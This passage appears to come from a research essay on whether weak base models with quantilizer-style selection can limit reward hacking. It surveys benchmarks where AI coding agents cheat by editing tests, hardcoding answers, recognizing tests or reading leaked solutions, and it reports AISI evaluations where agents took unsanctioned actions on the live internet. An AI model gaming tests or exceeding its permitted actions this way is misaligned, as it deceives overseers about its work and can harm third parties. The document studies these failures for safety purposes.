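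A clean record also applies only to the conditions tested. Both Claude models did exploit some of the harder versions of Thaman's tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that the absence of observed failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Older models

Choosing an older model to get one with less reinforcement learning doesn't reliably lower the exploit rate. In Thaman's results, GPT-4o, which came before OpenAI's reasoning models, has the lowest rate of the OpenAI models. Anthropic's Sonnet models don't follow this pattern. In order of release, their rates are 0.6%, 3.9% and 0.0%, so a company that went back from Sonnet 4.5 to 3.7 would have made its base worse.

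Another benchmark, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), found the same thing with a different method. It took tasks from two established coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer of a single test, as happened with the delivery-date function and its faulty leap-year test. The "conflicting" version repeats a test with a different expected answer, so the same input has to give two different results. A solution that follows the instructions can't pass either version, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

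The researchers used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, where models fix problems in real software projects with many files, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. Each task came in both versions. An AI model wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers then threw out any altered tests that the known correct fix or an empty submission could pass.

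Models could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the specification. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and o3 49%.

More capable models generally cheated more. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated more than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, which are both newer and more capable. OpenAI's newer models showed less of this improvement. Age seems to matter mainly as a clue to how developers trained a model. An older model may cheat less because it predates heavy reinforcement learning, or more because it predates efforts to discourage cheating.

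OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same month, April 2025, so comparing them nearly removes age as a factor. Zhong and colleagues collected only 13 cheating transcripts from GPT-4.1 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, across two set-ups. If the model attempted each task once in each set-up, it cheated in 13 of 698 runs, or about 2%, compared with 49% for o3. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so this fits Thaman's results on reinforcement learning, although the two models surely differ in other ways.

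The cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench* aren't estimates of e for ordinary work, because honest solutions always fail its tests but pass most real test suites. The rates also reflect up to ten submissions, whereas e describes a single output. Allowing several submissions instead of one made only a modest difference, raising the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

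The setting mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5 exploited loopholes in 76% of one-off tasks in SWE-bench and 2.9% in LiveCodeBench, although the tests were altered in the same way. The models also had a full set of tools in SWE-bench, whereas in LiveCodeBench they only submitted code. The wording of the instructions also changed the rates greatly. If a company picks its base from a published ranking and then uses it on a different kind of task, the change of task could easily raise the exploit rate by more than the choice of model lowered it.

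Models also cheated in different ways, some easier to detect than others. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the test files, which takes no skill and leaves an obvious trace. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over four methods, including code that recognizes a particular test and code that counts how often a test has called it so that it can give a different answer the second time. An inspector estimating e would probably miss more of these exploits.

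### Exploits that take skill

None of the exploits so far required much expertise, and a weak model's advantage should be largest for exploits that do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. It reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity of this kind in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

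The earlier models did less harm here, perhaps because they were less inclined to attack or because they lacked the skill. A much weaker model should do even less harm if the reason was lack of skill, but not necessarily if it was inclination.

A model could exploit loopholes less often than Astra and still do so too often to serve as a base. A user who accepts at most a 5% chance of an exploit needs e to be at most 5% even without selection, and at most 0.5% with q = 0.1.

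OpenAI reports the opposite result overall. In its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a newer model may follow restrictions more reliably across many situations and still be more dangerous in the few where a difficult attack would help it finish the task. Averaging e over tasks again hides this difference. Someone who relied on the overall figure would conclude that Astra was the safer base, and would probably be wrong for a task that offered an opening for this kind of attack.

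One incident shows how unevenly such behaviour can be distributed among strong models. AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with its filters against cyber misuse disabled. These counts aren't exploit rates for each model, because one run could contain several actions and the 122 runs covered several models.

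### Is there a general effect of scale?

Some researchers expect exploitation to get worse as models improve. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that a reward always simplifies what people want, and that stronger models under stronger optimization find more of what the simplification leaves out. They describe four stages of escalation. A model first exaggerates surface features that raters like, such as length or flattery. It then fabricates reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer, manipulates the judge, and finally tampers with the tests or tools.

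If this is right, a weak model can still produce exploits, because long-windedness and flattery belong to the first stage, and both count as exploits when the scorer is a reward model that overrates them. A company that ranks dialogue with a reward model would therefore benefit less from a weak base model than a company worried about its agents breaking into servers.

The evidence that models exploit loopholes steadily more as they become more capable is thinner than the argument suggests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They noted that base rates were low and that nobody had confirmed that the behaviour emerges under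 natural conditions. The rating may already be too cautious for the strongest systems, because AISI's incident involved later models in an evaluation that reached the live internet. The rating remains relevant to the older models that the weak-model proposal would use.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) follow two rules that guard against drawing a general law of scale from results like these. They label a finding from a single model family or a single preprint as specific to that model or study, and they avoid comparing numbers across papers whose protocols measure different things. Under the first rule, the rise from 8% to 65% in Beigi and colleagues' experiment is a finding about Qwen2.5 models trained on contest problems with three known loopholes. Under the second, that 65% should not be compared with R1-Zero's 13.9% or GPT-5's 76%, because the 65%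 follows deliberate training on a flawed reward, the 13.9% comes from tasks with an honest solution, and the 76% comes from tasks without one. A company considering a 1.5-billion-parameter model as its base would still have to sample that model on its own tasks and count the exploits.

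## What happens to exploit rates when the task is too hard

Most published exploit rates come from tasks the models can usually do. Even the least successful model in Thaman's benchmark completed 76% of the standard tasks. If a quantilizer's weak base model succeeded that often, a company would have little reason to select among many of its outputs, so a quantilizer is useful mainly on tasks the base model usually fails. Rates measured on easier tasks apply to these harder ones only if failing doesn't make the model more likely to exploit loopholes.

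### When honest work can't pass the tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases with their expected answers, and the script that ran the tests. The agent could read and edit all of these files. The researchers withheld up to ten test cases per problem, and a person reviewed the solutions that AI judges or automatic checks had flagged.

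In nine of the problems, the tests reject correct answers. Some tests accept only one of several valid outputs, and others include a case that breaks the problem's own rules. Gabor and colleagues call these problems ambiguous, and agents were much more likely to hardcode test answers on them.

| Agent | Model | Hardcoded, 145 unambiguous problems | Hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
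| Codex | GPT-5 | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44.4%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33.3%) |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 (0%) | 2 (22.2%) |

The second sample is tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for Codex's rate of 4 out of 9 is wide, from about 14% to 79%. Its lower end is still well above 3.8%, the upper end of the interval for the unambiguous problems. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

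An ambiguous problem isn't necessarily harder to solve, but a model's honest work on it fails the tests, as a weak model's does when a problem is too hard. On an ambiguous problem, GPT-5 may have a correct solution, which the weak model lacks on a problem that is too hard. GPT-5 may then hardcode a different correct answer to satisfy the tests, which does little harm. Gabor and colleagues suspect that models do this more readily than they hardcode a wrong answer.

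A model can also hardcode an answer after nearly solving an ordinary problem. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents, found only two cases of hardcoding across all its problems, languages and models. Both came from GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule, failed one visible test and added an exception for that test's input.

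But hopeless tasks don't always produce high exploit rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and has judges decide whether the submitted solution exploits them. The exploit rate was 82.5% in one family of tasks but only 16.3% in a family where the data contain no signal to learn. The judging rule explains part of the difference. Agents often read the test labels in the no-signal tasks, but judges counted this as reward hacking only if the submitted solution used them.

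The same models can exploit loopholes at very different rates on different benchmarks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on three benchmarks. The models exploited loopholes in at most 2% of samples on EvilGenie, in 23% to 45% of runs on the researchers' own benchmark, and in 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench. The benchmarks also differ in which loopholes they offer, so difficulty can't explain all of the variation.

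### Falling rates on a fixed benchmark

Gabor and colleagues also compared ten models in the same set-up. They found no significant overall trend in exploit rates over time, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer and more capable ones tended to have lower rates. They caution that hacking may have moved to harder tasks rather than decreased. The benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models met fewer problems they couldn't solve.

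Suppose a model exploits loopholes only when it can't solve a task honestly, and does so in 5% of those cases. On a benchmark where it solves 90% of the tasks, its exploit rate e is 0.5%. If a company uses it on harder tasks, of which it solves only 15%, e is 4.25%. With q = 0.2, the bound e/q rises from 2.5% to about 21%, although the model hasn't changed.

This calculation assumes the 5% stays the same as tasks get harder. The rate could rise if a model tries more shortcuts when honest work looks hopeless, or fall if the model no longer understands the task well enough to find them.

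### Harder versions of the same tasks

Thaman's benchmark includes a harder variant of every task, with the same loopholes but two to ten times as much data, more misleading files, and tighter limits on time and memory. An honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including the two with no recorded exploits on the standard tasks.

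| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

For a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and DeepSeek-V3 as its base, the upper bound on the exploit rate rises from 6% on the standard tasks to 39% on the harder variants. V3 also loses much of its advantage over its sibling R1-Zero, which exploited loopholes 23 times as often as V3 on the standard tasks but less than six times as often on the harder variants.

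Thaman notes that a rise from zero to 1.8% isn't statistically significant on its own. The argument that harder tasks raise exploit rates depends on the rate having gone up for every model. The models completed most of the standard tasks, so they could probably still do many of the harder variants. The experiment therefore tests harder tasks, but not necessarily ones that are too hard for the models.

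Games allow finer control over difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in a collection of text games to create Hack-Verifiable TextArena. The agent can browse a simulated file system that contains a solution file and the game's source code, which has an exploitable bug. Software detects when the agent uses the solution file or the bug.

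The researchers set five levels of difficulty in each of three games. In the word game Wordle, they cut the number of guesses from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, they raised the number of disks from three to seven, which lengthens the shortest honest solution from 7 moves to 127. In a sliding-tile puzzle, they increased the initial shuffle from 5 random moves to 50. Five models, including Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each played every game ten times at every level, for a total of 750 games.

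The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. With only ten games per setting, one extra hack changes a rate by ten percentage points, so the consistency across settings matters more than any single rate. In one Wordle game that allowed two guesses, a model began by reading the source code, found a bug that reveals letters of the secret word, and decided to exploit it.

Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench shows a similar effect on 89 coding and command-line tasks. Each task has an extra folder with the reference solution and tests, and a note to leave the folder alone. Any access to those files counts as a hack. Roth and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long models took to solve them honestly, into 40 easy, 27 medium and 22 hard tasks. The hard group includes tasks that no model solved. Agents still tended to hack more on harder tasks when the prompt included a warning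 to avoid an unspecified vulnerability.

That result averages over five models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 52 of the 113 runs with a hack. Longer tasks also give an agent more time to come across the folder. This probably explains only part of the effect, because half of the first hacks happened in the first quarter of a run.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied 20 tasks from three large open-source software projects. The environment contained no leaked answers, so the study measured attempts to find them. Models typically started with honest work and began looking for the official fix when they got stuck. More of the eight models in the main comparison tended to look for it on harder tasks, though none did on two tasks.

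Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between repeated attempts. This variation is large when a model succeeds only sometimes and close to zero when it always fails. The tasks are therefore at the edge of the models' ability, and the study can't show what happens on much harder ones.

### How failure can lead to an exploit

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for an internal state that builds up as a task goes wrong. They had three models with 20 to 31 billion parameters write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. For each model, the researchers used the difference in average internal activity between the two kinds of story to measure what they call task badness. This measure rises when a message tells the model that its fix has failed more times.

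On ImpossibleBench tasks, task badness in Qwen3.6-27B rose over the ten turns before the model first tampered with the tests, but barely changed in runs without cheating. When researchers directly altered the model's internal activity to reduce task badness, cheating on one task fell from 97% to 39% of runs. Increasing task badness raised cheating on another task from 41% to 87%. After a moderate reduction, Qwen still recognized that the tests were impossible to pass, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

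A weak model on a hard task would probably go through many failed attempts on each candidate if it saw its test results while working, but not if it wrote each candidate in one go without test feedback. A company that measures exploit rates in one setting can't assume they hold in the other.

The pattern was less clear in GPT-OSS-20B, where task badness was about as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Models can also cheat without failing repeatedly first. In Ghosh (2026), *Truthgate*, three Claude models cheated 55 times on altered contest problems, and 16 of those times they wrote the cheat into their first solution, before running any tests.

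### Whether the rate falls again

A model too weak to understand a task may also miss its loopholes. For a model that turns to exploits only when honest work fails, the exploit rate is the product of three probabilities: that honest work fails, that the model then finds a loophole, and that it uses the loophole successfully. As tasks get harder, the probability of failure levels off near 1. If the tasks also become too confusing for the model to find or use loopholes, the exploit rate starts to fall.

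How a harder task affects the exploit rate depends on how much skill the loophole takes. A weak model can still copy the expected answers when a date calculation is too hard, but it may not understand a speed measurement well enough to manipulate it.

In another Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues kept the game the same and made the solution file harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to list the contents of a folder to find it. Both models can list a folder, so they seem to have missed the loophole because they didn't look for it.

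Their comparison of 12 models on 21 games offers limited evidence about weaker models. Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5.4-mini won least often without hacking. The table compares these three models' average hack rates with those of the other nine.

| Loophole | Three weakest models | Other nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 40.0% | 33.0% |
| Hidden solution file | 3.7% | 15.8% |
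| Reading the opponent's instructions | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| Changing what the opponent sees | 0.0% | 5.1% |

The weakest models rarely used loopholes that required searching through files, but they used bugs at least as often as the stronger models did. Roth and colleagues point out that a less capable model may trigger a bug by accident. The comparison is rough because the nine stronger models differ widely, with rates for the hidden file ranging from 0% to 56%.

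Accidental exploits could keep the overall rate high even if a weak model never looks for a loophole. *SpecBench* (2026) tested models on long coding tasks, using both visible and held-out tests. Weak and strong models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. Some of this gap surely comes from honest mistakes, but if the visible tests are the scorer, programs with those mistakes still score well without doing what the designers wanted.

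Passing the visible tests also takes some skill. On EvilGenie's unambiguous problems, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 30 solutions that used a rough rule of thumb instead of solving the problem in general, and Codex wrote one. Only six of Claude's 30 passed the visible tests, so a scorer based on those tests would have ranked most of the others low. On harder problems, even fewer might pass.

None of these experiments tests a weak model on tasks ranging from ones it can do to ones far beyond it, so they can't show whether its exploit rate rises and then falls as tasks get harder. The weakest models in EvilGenie are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench covers only frontier models. The TextArena comparison includes some smaller models but keeps the difficulty of each game fixed. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked less than the larger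 ones, but the experiment varied model size rather than task difficulty.

Ghosh found low cheating rates in both the weakest and the strongest models tested. On impossible contest problems, Claude Haiku 5.5 cheated in 1.7% of runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 21.7% and Opus 5.5 in 2.8%. Haiku may have missed the loophole, or its training may have made it less inclined to use it. In a small pilot, the much weaker Qwen3.5-4B was asked to repair simple programs whose tests contradicted each other. When the prompt didn't forbid editing the tests, it edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and said so. A model with four billion parameters can therefore find a loophole that takes no skill, at least in a simple program.

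### Measuring the weak model on its own tasks

A fair audit would test the weak model on the tasks the company wants it to do, including those it almost always fails. The model should have the same prompt, tools, visible tests and number of attempts as in actual use. The auditors should group the tasks by the model's success rate and report an exploit rate for each group instead of a single average.

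For a target exploit rate of 0.1%, the 3/N rule requires 3,000 clean outputs at each level of difficulty. Three levels require 9,000, which take 150 hours to inspect at one minute each. The model may also produce exploits on the hardest tasks, which would mean the company can't use it there with the intended q.

According to Ulurmak and Kurban, a defensible report of reward hacking should name the unit of analysis and the number of independent runs, and say whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code. It should also give the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit and say whether the behaviour persists after the designers close the loophole.

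Automated inspection may be least reliable on the tasks where exploits are most common. As a judge in EvilGenie, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 confirmed cases of hacking or rule-of-thumb solutions, both on ambiguous problems. Held-out tests also failed to catch three of Claude's rule-of-thumb solutions. The company would need people to check a sample of the outputs its detectors had cleared, especially on the hardest tasks, and to repeat this audit before giving the model harder work.

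## How far selection can make up for a weaker model

A weak model with a low exploit rate is useful as a base only if selection can raise its success rate far enough. The inequality that limits the exploit rate to e/q also limits the success rate, and on long tasks that limit can be very low.

### The s/q ceiling

The derivation is the same as for e/q, with the sum taken over the outputs that truly do the task:

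chance of success = sum of Q(a) over all successes ≤ (sum of D(a) over all successes)/q = s/q

Selection reaches this ceiling only if the scorer ranks the successes above everything else. If s is larger than q, the top fraction can consist entirely of successes, so the ceiling is 100%.

If a company wants an 80% success rate from a model that succeeds 2% of the time, q can be at most 0.02/0.8 = 0.025. If it also accepts at most a 5% chance of an exploit, the model's exploit rate e can't exceed 0.125%. On harder tasks, where the model's success rate s is 0.2%, q has to fall to 0.0025 and the highest acceptable e to 0.0125%. So the exploit rate would have to fall as fast as the success rate, but Thaman found that exploit rates rise when tasks get harder.

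If s is zero, the ceiling is zero for every q. Selection changes only how often the weak model's outputs appear, so even a scorer that could identify a perfect solution can't select one that the model never writes.

If each independent draw from the weaker model has probability s of success, best-of-n with a perfect scorer succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. When s is small, reaching a 50% chance of success takes about 0.69/s draws.

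### Selection in three games

Carey's experiments with human demonstrations show that selection can fall well short of the ceiling in practice. In the hill-driving game, the scorer measured how far to the right the car was at each moment, while Carey wanted the car to reach the finish quickly. In video pinball, the scorer measured the game score, but Carey wanted a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers. In the hopping game, the scorer measured forward lean. The quantilizers used the top-scoring half, quarter, tenth or hundredth of the attempts.

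Quantilizing clearly beat imitating all the attempts only in the hopping game, and only with q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but imitation was one of the baselines and did somewhat better than quantilization in the other two games.

The hopping result shows that selection can help even with a crude scorer. The attempts with the most forward lean were generally better hops, so ranking by lean picked out good demonstrations.

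The failures may come more from imitation than from selection. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little data for training a network. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring games, but stricter selection didn't clearly raise even the game score. Sampling from a language model doesn't require training a network on the selected examples.

### A twelve-hour task

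AI agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. The research organisation METR summarizes this with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) stresses that the time horizon isn't how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for other lengths. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work a human would need, its success rate halves with each additional horizon:

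s = 2^−(task length / time horizon)

This would happen if a task were a long chain of subtasks and failing any one of them ended the attempt. Doubling the length of the task would then square the success rate.

A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete a 12-hour task with probability 2^−12, or about 0.00024. It would need about 2,800 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, while a model with a 12-hour horizon would need one. This assumes the company selects among finished attempts instead of checking the work at each step.

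The extra draws also tighten the safety requirement. With 2,800 draws, the guarantee limits the chance of an exploit to 5% only if the weak model's exploit rate is below about 0.0018%. A company that takes a single output from the strong model can meet the same limit with an exploit rate of 5%.

These two horizons are close to those of real models. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes in January 2026 and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes in March. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because between the two estimates METR removed a penalty on steep curves that it had included by mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

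The statistical uncertainty matters more than the correction. METR's confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Under Ord's rule, a 12-hour task would take about four million draws at the lower end and about 77 at the upper end. Uncertainty about the strong model, Opus 4.6, matters much less. Its horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out tasks with public solutions, which raises the draws it needs from one to two.

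The same rule shows how quickly an older base falls behind. METR estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 109 days on its previous set of tasks. The table uses the 89-day figure and a task that the newest model completes half the time, which is a task as long as that model's horizon.

| Age of the base relative to the newest model | Its horizon relative to the newest model's | Success rate s | Draws for an even chance |
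|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months older | 1/2 | 25% | 3 |
| 6 months older | 1/4 | 6.25% | 11 |
| 9 months older | 1/8 | 0.39% | 178 |
| 12 months older | 1/16 | 0.0015% | about 45,000 |

If Ord's rule held exactly, a base from the previous six months would be practical on such a task, but one from a year earlier would not.

### How METR's curve changes the tail

METR itself doesn't assume a constant failure rate. It fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, which gives:

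s = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^β)

The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. One can calculate it by comparing the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, with the usual 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is 1. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so β was between about 0.77 and 1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was close to four.

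Hamilton (2026) fitted a different curve, the Weibull, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton's estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6. Because of these estimates, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

The choice of curve has a huge effect on the 12-hour task. The table applies each one to a model with a one-hour horizon.

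| Curve | Success rate s on a 12-hour task | Draws for an even chance, if every such task has this s |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.024% | 2,839 |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 4.6% | 15 |
| METR's logistic, β = 1 | 7.7% | 9 |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.77 | 12.8% | 6 |

The data aren't enough to determine which curve is right this far from the horizon. Ord notes that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well overall but differ greatly for very short and very long tasks.

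METR's curve is also sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the best-fitting curve became steeper and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more success on very long tasks.

### Why an average success rate can mislead

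The 7.7% in the table is an average over many 12-hour tasks, and the nine draws would be enough only if every task had that success rate. Ord warned in 2025 that some tasks are probably easier per hour than others. Averaging over such tasks would make the failure rate seem to fall as a task went on, even if it was constant within each task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes this precise. Whenever β is at most 1, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates, provided the rates differ between tasks. For β = 1, the rates have to follow an exponential distribution, and one can then calculate how the success rates of a model with a one-hour horizon are spread over 12-hour tasks:

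- The average success rate is 7.7%, but the median is 0.024%, exactly what the constant-failure rule gives.
- The model succeeds more than half the time on 5.6% of the tasks.
- On 32% of the tasks, it succeeds less than once in a million attempts.

Nine draws would then solve about 21% of the tasks, and solving half of them would take about 2,500 draws. For a typical task, METR's curve may imply almost the same number of draws as Ord's original rule, even though it looks much more favourable to a weak model.

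Repeated runs of the same task can show whether tasks really differ this much, which the curve alone can't. If most of a model's successes come from a few easy tasks, its runs on any one task will tend to all pass or all fail. In an analysis Zhao cites, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

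Zhao used this kind of agreement to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task, and found no clear evidence of a decline for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the estimates pointed to a rising failure rate. In the newer dataset, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. With Zhao's median estimate for 20 models, the calculation above gives a lower share of tasks solved by nine draws, about 16% instead of 21%. Zhao's method assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from the data.

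In METR's results, Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded on one AI-research task, while Opus 4.6 always did. But METR typically runs each task only eight times, and a model with a 31% success rate would fail all eight runs about 5% of the time. The results therefore don't show whether Opus 4.5 would have been a usable source of candidate actions for that task.

### What repeated sampling has achieved

The best-known test of repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old and weak. It drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem and measured the share of problems that at least one solution solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one draw and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with a single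 attempt.

The gains were large, but much smaller than the average success rates would imply if every problem were equally hard for the model (last column of the table).

| Model and benchmark | Solved with one draw | Number of draws | Solved by at least one draw | Expected if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | nearly 100% |
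| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | about 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | nearly 100% |
| Eight Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Gemma-2B failed about 93% of the contest problems on all 10,000 attempts. By the 3/N rule, its success rate on each of these problems is below about 0.03%. The Pythia models solved none, even the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training, since the much smaller Gemma-2B solved some.

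Some of the successes may also not be genuine. The mathematics benchmark checks only the final answer, so 10,000 draws from a tiny model will include lucky guesses. On the software issues, any output that passes the tests counts as a solution, even if it exploits the tests. The share of problems solved is therefore an upper limit on the share a quantilizer could solve legitimately with the same draws.

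Sampling a weak model can be cheap. With the same agent software, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues at about 3.6 cents per issue, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% at 17 cents per issue. At DeepSeek's price, 250 attempts cost $1.80 per issue, about ten times as much as one attempt by Claude, and solved twice as many issues.

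Whether selection can make up for a weaker model depends on the task. With the same amount of computation, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters solved more mathematics problems than one with 70 billion, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contest problems. These comparisons assume that the system can recognize a correct solution. When Brown and colleagues used majority voting or a reward model to pick the final answer to mathematics problems, drawing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 barely helped.

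### Models before reinforcement learning

Selection works best when the weak model already produces the right solutions, but rarely. A language model may be in this position before reinforcement learning, rarely producing the right solutions that it produces more often afterwards.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared original models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The training rewarded correct answers and working code. The trained models did better with one sampled answer per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of samples.

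In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 69.1% with 256. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 28.3% with one attempt but only 63.9% with 256. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, the original model solved 23 problems in repeated attempts and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is much harder.

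Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. It also raised the number of problems that the model never solved. If they are right, a company could use the model from before reinforcement learning and recover most of the later version's abilities by drawing more samples. This possibility is encouraging for the weak-model proposal, because Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that reinforcement learning may be what makes a model exploit loopholes. It also partly answers the forum commenter who expected a model without that training to perform too poorly to be useful.

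The same reasoning also applies to exploits. If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model could already do, the shortcuts that a trained model takes were probably also present in the original model at a low rate. Picking from hundreds of samples with a flawed scorer could select those shortcuts too. Yue and colleagues didn't measure exploits, so we can't tell from their results whether solutions or shortcuts would increase more.

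Sampling can't close every gap between models. Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 performed much better than its original version, however many samples each was given. It had apparently learned solutions from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that the original almost never produced.

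Longer or better reinforcement learning might do the same. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on problems that a model answers in a single response, and they left open whether a model given much more training would overtake the original. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems ordered by difficulty can take a model beyond what its original version could do. This is plausible, since a model that never solves a hard problem earns no reward for it, but practice on easier ones may raise its success rate enough for it to start learning. On problems that a strong model learned to solve in this way, its original version would have a success rate close to zero, and no practical number of draws would make up the difference.

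## Exploits per success after selection

When a weak model almost never solves a problem, its few correct outputs have to compete for selection with whatever exploits it produces. Suppose correct outputs and exploits all get the top score, everything else scores lower, and the system samples until it finds a top score. Each draw is a success with probability s, an exploit with probability e, and otherwise something the system throws away. The output it returns is then an exploit with probability

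exploit share = e/(e + s)

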